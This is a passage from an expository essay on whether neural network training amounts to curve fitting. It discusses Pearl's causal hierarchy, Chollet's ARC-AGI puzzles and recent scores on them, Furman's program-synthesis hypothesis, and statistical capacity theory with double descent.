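Pearl's example of the second case is a barometer. Its needle falls before a storm, so it predicts storms, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. A million more rows of data would make the estimate of the 0.8 more accurate but still wouldn't show which mechanism produced the data. Pearl adds that a more sophisticated loss function doesn't help either if it still measures only a property of the observed data.

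The observed association can even be the opposite of the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which patients who took a drug had a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Yet 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. The drug harms patients on average, but the doctors had been good at choosing the ones it would help.

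A randomised experiment solves this problem because it measures the effect of an intervention directly, but it still can't answer every question at the third level. Suppose a trial finds that half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial's results would be the same either way. But a patient who died after treatment would have died anyway in the first case, and would certainly have lived without it in the second.

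Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Whatever mechanisms produced some observations, other mechanisms would produce the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. Similarly, experiments almost never determine all the counterfactuals. Here, "almost never" means that if we drew the mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of an exception would be zero.

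They also warn against reading the theorem as a proof that nobody can learn causes from observations. Assumptions about the mechanisms can fill the gap. For example, suppose a researcher assumes that gender (z) affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, and that nothing else affects both. Then

$$
P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)
$$

Everything on the right-hand side is a first-level quantity that a network could estimate, and Pearl thinks deep learning is excellent for this step. But the assumption can't come from the data. The theorem resembles Wolpert's no-free-lunch results in showing that a learner needs something besides data, which for causal questions has to be an assumption about what causes what.

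### Data that contain experiments

The theorem applies to systems whose data come only from passive observation, and language models don't clearly fit that description. After trying ChatGPT, Pearl said in an interview with Mackenzie (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, 2023) that he had to reconsider his proof because he had not taken into account that the training text could itself contain causal information.

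Pearl had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which a captain gives a signal, two soldiers shoot and the prisoner dies. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT digressed at first, for example by warning that it is dangerous to shoot people. After more prompting, it answered correctly that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl gave this answer an A+.

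The sentence "I pushed the needle down and it stayed sunny", written about a barometer, describes an intervention, but to a language model it is a string of tokens like any other. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned only associations between words, although the words record what people found out by doing things. So a system limited to Pearl's first level with respect to text can still correctly answer second- and third-level questions about the world the text describes.

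Pearl kept part of his argument. He said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, so a user who moved from the firing squad to an inoculation problem with the same structure would have to prompt it again from scratch. That may have been true of ChatGPT in 2023, but it is a claim about how one system generalises, and the theorem doesn't imply it. In January 2026 Pearl was still discussing with the podcaster Sam Harris why large language models won't lead to AI with general human abilities (*AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, 2026).

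Systems that learn by trial and error also gather second-level data. A chess program picks a move and finds out what follows. Bareinboim and colleagues list this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, at the second level. Pearl told Mackenzie he would put it at "level one and three-fourths", because a program that has tried two moves can't infer anything about a third, or about what happens if it combines two actions.

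This is right for the table in Q-learning, but a network assigns values even to moves it has never tried, and AlphaZero won games in positions that no one had played before. The accuracy of these values depends on the network's inductive bias, so Pearl has identified a real gap, but every learner faces the same gap between seen and unseen inputs. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, for instance by having them write programs and run them to test whether they work.

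### Do robust agents need a causal model?

Pearl thinks a machine can't adapt to changed conditions without a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, but their version weakens his case against learning systems.

They consider an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. It has to do well after many different interventions on its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. The doctor has to judge the patients' risks at once, without experimenting on them.

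The proof uses the points at which the agent switches its guess. In the earlier example with two mechanisms for X and Y, suppose an agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly without seeing X. We tell it that someone will set X to 1 with probability p, and will otherwise set Y to 0. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.8p, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when p passes 0.625. If Y causes X, the probability is only 0.5p, so 1 is never the better guess. Someone who sees only the agent's guesses can therefore tell the mechanisms apart and recover the 0.8 by dividing 0.5 by 0.625.

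Richens and Everitt extend this to almost all environments with finitely many variables. If the agent always acts optimally, its choices reveal the complete causal model of everything that affects its score. If it scores slightly below the best possible, they reveal an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. The result holds regardless of how the agent works or was trained. A neural network that did well under all these interventions would have to contain the causal information, even if its developers never mentioned causes.

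Pearl is therefore right that robust behaviour requires a causal model, but a network may still be able to learn one. The theorem doesn't show that existing networks have done so, because it requires good performance under a very large set of interventions, which no one has demonstrated for a language model. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's action doesn't change the environment that determines its score, which includes diagnosis but not chess. A follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the claim to tasks like chess. Richens and Everitt also point out that training can't produce a causal model if the training data don't determine one. This applies to a network that sees only the table of X and Y, and to one that learns from medical records in which doctors chose treatments for unrecorded reasons.

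### What a low-level description rules out

Many people repeat the phrase "just curve fitting" without the theorem. In *QOTD*, the journalist Keumars Afifi-Sabet (2026) presented Pearl's remark that deep learning has given us "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" as capturing the central dispute in modern AI. The phrase describes how a system works at a low level, so concluding that the system lacks some high-level ability requires another premise.

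*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this step the "redescription fallacy". A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and brains think even though their activity consists of neurons firing. Similarly, a language model does linear algebra and predicts the next token, but we can't tell from this whether its operations, as organised in a trained network, carry out the same procedures as a mind.

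Millière and Buckner consider the argument valid only if it comes with evidence that the kind of system described is inherently incapable of the ability in question. Pearl offers such evidence, so he does not commit the fallacy. But his theorem is about the data. It applies equally to a human statistician who has only passive observations, and it stops applying to a network whose data include experiments or reports of them. For everything else, Millière and Buckner think we have to look at how trained models behave and at what happens inside them, where researchers have found some recognisable algorithms.

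### Chollet's argument from new tasks

In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), Chollet described a network as a chain of smooth transformations from inputs to outputs. Training data constrain such a function near the training examples, but much less elsewhere. Chollet calls the network's behavior between examples interpolation, a looser use of the word than the one that requires a function to pass exactly through every training point.

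His example was sending a rocket to the moon. A network that learned launch settings by fitting would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, and more if the destination changed. Human engineers worked out the physics and needed only a few attempts.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet concluded that high scores on a familiar task are weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a rule, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and each puzzle has a different rule.

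For about five years the results supported Chollet. Language models grew enormously but, used in the ordinary way, solved only a few percent of the puzzles. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Unlike earlier models, o3 produces long chains of intermediate reasoning before it answers. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet announced the result, called it a genuine breakthrough, and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He guessed that o3 searches through possible step-by-step solutions written in ordinary language, using the network to estimate which ones are promising.

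So he changed his view of what these systems could do but kept part of his explanation. He had thought that a larger fitted function would not be enough, and he now attributed their abilities to combining such a function with a search carried out while working on the problem. The previous section described AlphaGo in a similar way. This explanation also implies a much weaker limit, since developers can add the search, and by 2025 most leading developers had trained their models to reason in this way.

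### Puzzles and proofs in 2026

Chollet and colleagues released a harder version in March 2025. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper published that May, they reported that o3 scored only 3% on it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched *ARC-AGI-3*, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments where the solver has to act to find out what is going on. People could solve all of them, and the leading models scored under 1%. The November 2026 results below come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

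| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

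These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks fail on new tasks. Chollet's point about skill gained through training still applies to some extent, because a developer can train a model on many similar puzzles, which makes the test puzzles less new than they look. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two set-ups also shows how much the score depends on the software around a model. But ARC-AGI-3 was a new kind of test that the best models could hardly begin in March, and eight months later one of them had solved it.

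Practice on similar problems is a weaker explanation for research mathematics. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the proof was one of two events that had alarmed many people in the industry. No training set contained the proof. Most proofs by people fill in between known techniques, and one could say that this one does too. But if "interpolation" includes an argument that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years, then saying that networks interpolate no longer tells us what they can't do.

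AI's results in mathematics are weaker evidence about Pearl's argument, because a proof doesn't require knowing the effects of interventions. In 2018 Pearl told Quanta Magazine that the next step after curve fitting would be a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and find new answers to open questions. AI has now answered open questions in mathematics, but that field doesn't involve experiments.

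### Failures on easy questions

The same models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy, and critics can reasonably ask why a system that understands number theory would miscount objects in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes with 544 questions. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four versions, which set the same task but differ in a name, layout or detail. A model gets full credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on each of four attempts.

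The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which fails a model on a family of questions if even one of sixteen answers is wrong. Some drop is inevitable under that rule. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The models did much better than that because many of their errors came from the same model repeatedly failing the same question.

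The pattern of errors gives the critics some support. Among the twelve best models, most of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A person who can count objects would not usually fail on one particular arrangement of them. Kelly and colleagues also attribute 8% of wrong answers to models answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. When a well-known riddle had one crucial detail changed, a model sometimes gave the textbook answer to the original, as Chollet's account of stored patterns would predict.

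Other results fit that account less well. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting or misjudging a position, so they are better evidence about how models process images than about whether they can reason. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. On the first question of each family, individual raters were right 91% of the time, and all four agreed on the correct answer for only 86 of the 136 questions, but we don't conclude from these mistakes that the raters only match patterns. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that some earlier model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

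The exam barely tests Pearl's claims, because only eight of its 544 questions are about causes or counterfactuals, and those eight come from two families.

Results from Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence for the explanation that Chollet kept. They ran the same models with different amounts of intermediate reasoning. When they reduced reasoning from high to low, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score hardly changed. Google's smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 44.7% of all families with a lot of reasoning and 8.0% with none. A network is much less reliable when it has to answer immediately than when it can work in steps, at least on problems that have steps. But the network also produces those steps, one token at a time, with the parameters it got from training.

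## The case that large networks learn skills and programs

Some researchers accept that training is function fitting but think the phrase gives people the wrong idea of the result. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that the mathematics and code of deep learning look almost the same as those for fitting a statistical model, but he thinks training has more in common with teaching a student. Zach Furman goes beyond analogy in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). He proposes a more specific hypothesis, which could turn out to be false, that training searches for short programs that explain the data.

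### Fitting a model or teaching a student

Barak compares a statistician who fits a model to noisy data with a student who learns calculus by working through exercises. He thinks deep learning resembles the student in five ways.

| | Fitting a classical model | Teaching a student | Deep learning, according to Barak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner gains | An estimate of one function | A skill that helps with other tasks | Internal features that help with many tasks |
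| Mixing in other material | Can make fitting harder | Usually helps | Usually helps |
| Adding resources | Finer distinctions, with diminishing returns | A concept can suddenly "click" | Some abilities appear suddenly |
| Changing the loss or the data | Can change the result a lot | Different textbooks can teach the same skill | Matters less than the amount of resources |
| Difficulty of examples | Often about equal | Some exercises are hard for everyone | Some examples are hard for most networks |

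The first row is the most important. A common way to build an image classifier is to first train a deep network on unlabeled pictures, for instance by hiding part of each picture and having the network fill it in. The developer then uses labeled pictures to fit a simple linear classifier to the network's internal features. The second step is ordinary statistics, but most of the learning happens in the first, before the network is given any categories.

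Barak and colleagues also joined the first layers of a network trained without labels to the last layers of one trained with labels. The combined network lost little accuracy, so two different losses had led to similar internal features.

The third row contrasts with a typical statistical rule that the number of examples needed to reach error ε is proportional to 1/ε². Under that rule, if n examples give 90% accuracy, reaching 95% takes about 3n more. Whether networks gain abilities suddenly or gradually depends partly on how people measure those abilities.

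The function-fitting view can accommodate most of the table. In this view, features that help with other tasks are the inputs that training builds for the final regression. Mixing code with poetry need not worsen a language model's predictions, because the preceding text usually shows which one comes next. Barak himself notes that uneven difficulty would not be very surprising in statistics either. He also leaves "skill" undefined and calls the student metaphor "hardly perfect".

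But people who relied on the classical picture did make bad predictions. In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat argued from the bias-variance trade-off that general-purpose networks would be inadequate for hard problems in perception, and that people would have to build in the important features by hand. Barak's analogy would have been a better guide, but it doesn't explain why training produces reusable features, which Furman tries to do.

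### Programs as functions, and functions as programs

One reader of Furman's essay, who had done a doctorate in a program synthesis laboratory, thought its only point was that programs are fancy curves. Every program that turns inputs into outputs computes a function, so searching for programs means searching for functions. Furman agrees and considers this almost trivially true. It applies equally to the ninth-degree polynomial that failed on DS100's ten points.

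He claims that training a deep network favours short programs made of simple, reusable parts, even though the loss has no term for program length. Polynomial regression does not do this. Its model class is narrow, and the person who chose that class supplied the assumptions.

Furman uses "program" to mean a procedure built from small pieces that each take only a few inputs, as a logic gate takes two or three bits. For example, one program for addition on a clock with 113 hours stores the answers to all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Another adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is too large. Both compute the same function, but only the second could have been worked out from a fraction of the pairs. Researchers have watched small networks move from memorised answers to a compact method on this task.

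Any network is trivially a program, since a computer can run it. Furman compares the untrained network to a chip with a grid of generic logic components that an engineer can configure into many different circuits. His hypothesis is about the circuit that training produces, which may be much simpler than the grid.

### Solomonoff induction

Furman's ideal learner comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in the 1960s how to predict a sequence of bits by considering every possible program. Suppose we type random bits into a computer and run them as a program. The chance of typing one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so short programs turn up far more often than long ones. Solomonoff's probability for a sequence x is the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025),

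$$
M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},\qquad M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}
$$

where U is the computer, the sum covers all programs p whose output starts with x, and b is the next bit.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints those eight digits, then only 1s. Because the first program is 10 bits shorter, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

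This method comes with a guarantee that assumes nothing about where the data come from. Take any rival predictor with a program of ℓ bits, and let ν(x) be the probability it gives to the data. The sum M(x) includes that rival with weight 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ)ν(x). Taking logarithms gives

$$
-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\nu(x)+\ell
$$

Each side is a total log loss, the quantity that pretraining lowers in a language model. If the rival's program is 1,000 bits long, the total loss of Solomonoff's method is at most 1,000 bits higher over the whole sequence. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.001 bits per prediction on average.

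No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and there is no general way to tell which. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable substitute can be universal. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. Time-limited versions of Solomonoff's method exist, but Furman says that even the most efficient take exponential time.

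Program length also depends on the programming language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 19 counts. Suppose an unknown function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit, but at x = 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Most people prefer the first because it is shorter, but the second would be shorter in a language that had a one-letter name for it.

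Ebtekar and colleagues reply that we should measure length using only the languages and information we had before seeing the data. Someone could have guessed f(x) = x after the first example, but nobody could have singled out the cubic before seeing all three, except by luck. They prove that, measured this way, a predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff's method only if its code already contains extra information about the data.

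This is a good reason to want a learner that prefers short programs, but it doesn't show that neural networks are such learners. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction if we choose a suitable language and time limit, so the comparison rules nothing out until someone specifies both.

### The cost of approximating arbitrary functions

Furman argues that networks must be learning something like programs, starting from the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a network with one middle layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, if the layer is wide enough.

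*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) proves a simple version for one input between 0 and 1. Suppose the function's slope is never steeper than M and we want an error of at most ε. We cut the interval into M/ε pieces and approximate the function by a constant on each piece. One unit per piece switches on at the start of the piece and adds the change in height, so the network is in effect a lookup table. With a maximum slope of 2 and an error of 0.1, this takes 20 units.

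With d inputs, the pieces become boxes. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about 10 boxes for one input, 1,000 for three and 10^d in general. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the table would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

A cleverer construction would not remove the problem. Furman cites a 1989 theorem by Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli, which covers any method whose parameters change continuously with the function being approximated. Ignoring a constant factor, the number of parameters N must satisfy

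$$
N\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon^{-d/r}
$$

where r says how smooth the functions are, roughly how many times we can differentiate them. For r = 2, d = 784 and an error of 0.1, this is still 10³⁹².

Real networks classify such pictures with thousands or millions of parameters. The functions they learn must therefore be very unusual among smooth functions, and Furman thinks they are unusual in having efficient programs. Sutherland notes that if a computer can calculate a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in T steps, some network of size proportional to T² can compute it too. A network with on the order of a million units can therefore do the work of a thousand-step program, even if the inputs have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible combinations.

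This argument is convincing against lookup tables, but it leaves open what the structure is. For example, real pictures might vary in only a few ways, which would make the effective number of dimensions small without any interesting program. Furman acknowledges that approximation theory does not determine which kind of structure matters and looks for more evidence in the effect of depth.

### What extra layers can do

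If real problems are built up step by step, networks with few layers should have trouble with them. Depth-separation theorems show that a shallow network needs exponentially many units to represent certain functions that a deep network can represent with a modest number.

A sawtooth curve is the simplest example. Start with a single tooth, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two units that replace negative numbers with zero are enough to compute it:

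$$
g(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max\!\big(0,\,x-\tfrac12\big)
$$

The output of g can be fed back in as its input. As x crosses the interval, g(x) rises and falls once, so g(g(x)) rises and falls twice. Each further layer doubles the number of straight pieces, so twenty layers, with 40 units in total, produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with a single middle layer, each unit can add only one bend, so computing the same curve exactly requires 1,048,575 units.

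The deep network is efficient because each layer reuses the result of the one before. A shallow network can do many computations in parallel but can't carry out a long sequence of steps. Parity, Domingos's example of checking whether the number of 1s is odd, is another function that a deep network can compute efficiently in this way.

Furman concedes that these functions are mostly mathematical constructions and that each one alone is little evidence about realistic tasks. But he finds it suggestive that the functions where depth helps so much are consistently built in steps. This pattern is weaker evidence than the argument from dimension, because people who want to prove that depth matters naturally choose functions with many steps. The theorems also cover only what a network can represent, which, as Domingos warned, may differ from what it can learn.

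### Why training might prefer short programs

Lucius Bushnaq offers a possible mechanism in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with two other researchers. There are 2ⁿ programs of exactly n bits. If a function needs only ℓ of those bits, the other n − ℓ can be anything, so 2^(n−ℓ) of the programs compute it. The function's share of all the programs is therefore 2^(−ℓ), the same weight that Solomonoff gave it.

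If the weights leading out of a unit in a neural network are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output. A function that needs only a few units therefore leaves many weights free, and takes up a larger share of the space of possible weights. Someone who picked weights at random until they fitted the data would be more likely to get a simple function.

There is some evidence for this. Sterkenburg describes an experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who gave a network random weights and looked at which functions of binary inputs it computed. The network was exponentially more likely to compute functions whose output tables a standard compression algorithm could shorten a lot. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but thinks it shows a bias toward functions that one compression method handles well, not toward short programs in general.

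Training also moves from a starting point in small steps rather than picking weights at random. Dmitry Vaintrob, another participant in Bushnaq's discussion, thinks that what those steps can reach matters even more than how much space a function takes up. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that looking for the smallest weights that fit the data already gives a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. Developers often penalise large weights, but Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimise a related measure of weight size.

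### Short programs that training can't find

The commenter on Davis's essay asked what measure of simplicity would make a parity function complicated and protein folding simple. Program length is not that measure, because a short program can compute parity.

Suppose each input is 1,000 random bits, and the output indicates whether an odd number of the bits in ten secret positions are 1, except that 10% of the outputs have been flipped at random. A program for this rule only has to list the ten positions, which takes 78 bits because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. A learner with unlimited computing power could identify the positions from a few hundred examples, but a computer that tested a billion choices per second would need about eight million years to try them all.

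Finding k secret positions among n bits by brute force takes a number of steps that grows like nᵏ. Faster methods exist, but according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), every known algorithm has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) still describes learning noisy parities without a limit on k as an open problem. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) extends the difficulty to other functions with short descriptions, such as small decision trees, if certain problems from cryptography are as hard as people think.

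Without the noise, each example is a linear equation about the secret positions, and a computer can solve the equations quickly. Gradient descent has trouble even then, because finding only some of the positions doesn't lower the error. A program that has found nine of the ten is right only half the time, since the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. The loss therefore has almost no slope to follow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the general result that a method using only limited-precision averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to learn arbitrary parities.

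Networks can learn parities of a few bits, and longer ones if the training data break the problem into parts. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of problems, most of which are parities of three bits. Revealing one of the three bits reduces that problem to a parity of two, which a network can learn from far fewer examples.

Furman accepts that parities are easy for an ideal learner and hard for gradient descent, and adds an example from cryptography, which uses short programs whose outputs no fast test can distinguish from random ones. If ordinary training could learn such a program from its outputs, it would break the encryption that relies on the program.

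These examples refute the idea that networks will find any short program that fits the data. Any fast learner would fail on the cryptographic examples, so that failure isn't specific to neural networks. The examples don't refute a weaker version of the idea, in which training tends to find the shorter programs among those it can reach by steps that each lower the loss. This version could explain the commenter's pair of examples, if a partial understanding of protein folding improves predictions while a partial understanding of parity does not. But it makes reachability as important as length, and nobody has a general way to measure reachability.

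### What would count against Furman's hypothesis

Furman admits that no one can yet say exactly what a program is in a space of continuous weights. Suppose one setting of the weights carries out a program with an extra subroutine, and another carries out the same program without it. We can move from one setting to the other in tiny steps, with the network's outputs changing smoothly all the way, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. We also can't identify the program from outputs alone, since a table and a method for clock addition can have the same outputs.

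He hopes to base a definition on weights that can change without affecting the output, because they let a large network behave like a smaller one. He also can't say why gradient descent would find short programs efficiently when explicit searches for them take exponential time. He guesses that simple programs are steps toward more complicated ones, so training can build up the complicated ones gradually.

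His reply to people who look inside networks and find a mess creates a harder problem for testing the hypothesis. He calls their objection serious, but compares them to neuroscientists who study a games console's processor one transistor at a time and would also find a mess, even though the processor runs programs. The comparison is fair, but it means that failing to find programs in a network can't count as evidence against the hypothesis.

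Experiments on what networks learn could test Furman's substantive claim. Researchers could write programs of different lengths in a language fixed beforehand, generate training data from each, and match the data sets for smoothness and for how much partial solutions help. If Furman is right, networks should do better on new inputs when the program is shorter. If length makes no difference once the other properties are equal, the claim is false. In the nearest existing work, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs until the networks approximated Solomonoff's predictions on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems that the training data alone can't explain this success.

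The importance of reusable parts can be tested separately. One participant in Bushnaq's discussion tentatively calculated that, in a mathematical limit where the layers become extremely wide, a network behaves more like a polynomial fit and may not learn intermediate results at all. If such networks matched ordinary deep networks on language and images, there would be little reason to think that composing small steps explains deep learning's success.

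## Does statistical theory explain why large networks generalise?

DS100's ninth-degree polynomial had ten parameters for ten data points and predicted very badly. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection that many of the experiments below also use. The network had more than 200 parameters per training photograph, yet when it sorted new photographs into ten categories, it got only 4.7% wrong.

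Statisticians had a theory of overfitting long before large networks existed, but its best-known part gives no reason to expect them to generalise. Some researchers concluded that deep learning needs a new theory, while others think a less famous part of the old theory already explains why they do.

### What capacity theory predicts

Training error is a fair estimate of a function's true error if we pick the function before seeing the data. But in machine learning we pick a function because its training error is low, and if the model class is large enough, some function in it will match the training examples by luck. Statistical learning theory therefore measures the capacity of the whole class, meaning how well its functions can match arbitrary data.

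Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a straight line separates the good ones from the bad ones. Three mangoes whose points don't lie in a row can turn out good or bad in eight ways, and some line fits each of these ways. With four mangoes this is no longer true. If the points are the corners of a square and only the two at opposite ends of a diagonal are good, no line separates them from the other two.

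The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane it is three. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give the resulting guarantee for a class with VC dimension V and n training examples:

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{h}\,\big|\text{training error}(h)-\text{true error}(h)\big|\Big]\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{V\ln(n+1)}{n}}
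$$

The maximum runs over every function h in the class, so the guarantee holds whichever one training produces. With 50,000 examples and V = 3, the right-hand side is 0.10. It reaches 1 when V is about 289, and from then on the bound is what researchers call vacuous: it guarantees nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1. The capacity of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a network with millions of weights the right-hand side is many times greater than 1.

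Rademacher complexity measures capacity more directly. We keep the real inputs, replace each label by a coin flip σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the function that agrees best with the coin flips:

$$
\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{h}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]
$$

This is near 0 if no function does much better than chance and equals 1 if the class can fit every set of coin flips, in which case the resulting bound is also vacuous.

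Both measures lead to the same advice, which is to use a small class or penalise larger ones. They also fit the warning in a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie and colleagues that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues ran something close to the coin-flip test on real networks. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained networks that normally do well on these pictures. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. This required no changes to the training settings, and once the fitting started, it finished quickly.

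They also varied the share of labels they randomised. As that share rose from none to all, the error on new pictures rose to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten categories.

These results are a serious problem for capacity theory. A network trained on real labels and the same network trained on random labels belong to the same model class, so any measure of that class has the same value for both. Such a measure can't explain why only the first network works on new pictures.

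A natural fix is to count only the functions that training is likely to reach. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, derived bounds of this kind, but also found that for some models with more parameters than examples, every bound that has to hold for a whole set of functions at once is vacuous. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, cite a result of Nagarajan and Zico Kolter that some earlier bounds based on the size of the weights can rise as the training set grows, while the real error falls.

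### Double descent

Capacity theory suggests that test error should fall as a model grows, reach a minimum and then rise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they called double descent. The error rises as the model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example, then falls again beyond that size, sometimes below the first minimum.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern networks. Lafon and Thomas describe an experiment in which Nakkiran's group trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after making 15% of the training labels wrong. The error also rose and fell again while a single network was training. Nakkiran and colleagues explained both effects in terms of the number of examples a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. In their account, the error peaks when that number is close to the number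 of training examples.

We can calculate the peak exactly for linear regression. Suppose there are n examples, each with d independent inputs drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and the outputs contain noise with variance σ². The part of the squared error on new examples that comes from fitting this noise is

$$
\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\;\;\text{if } d<n-1,\qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\;\;\text{if } d>n+1
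$$

When d is larger than n, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the second formula applies to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With 100 examples, the results are:

| Number of inputs | Error from fitted noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,100 | 0.1 |

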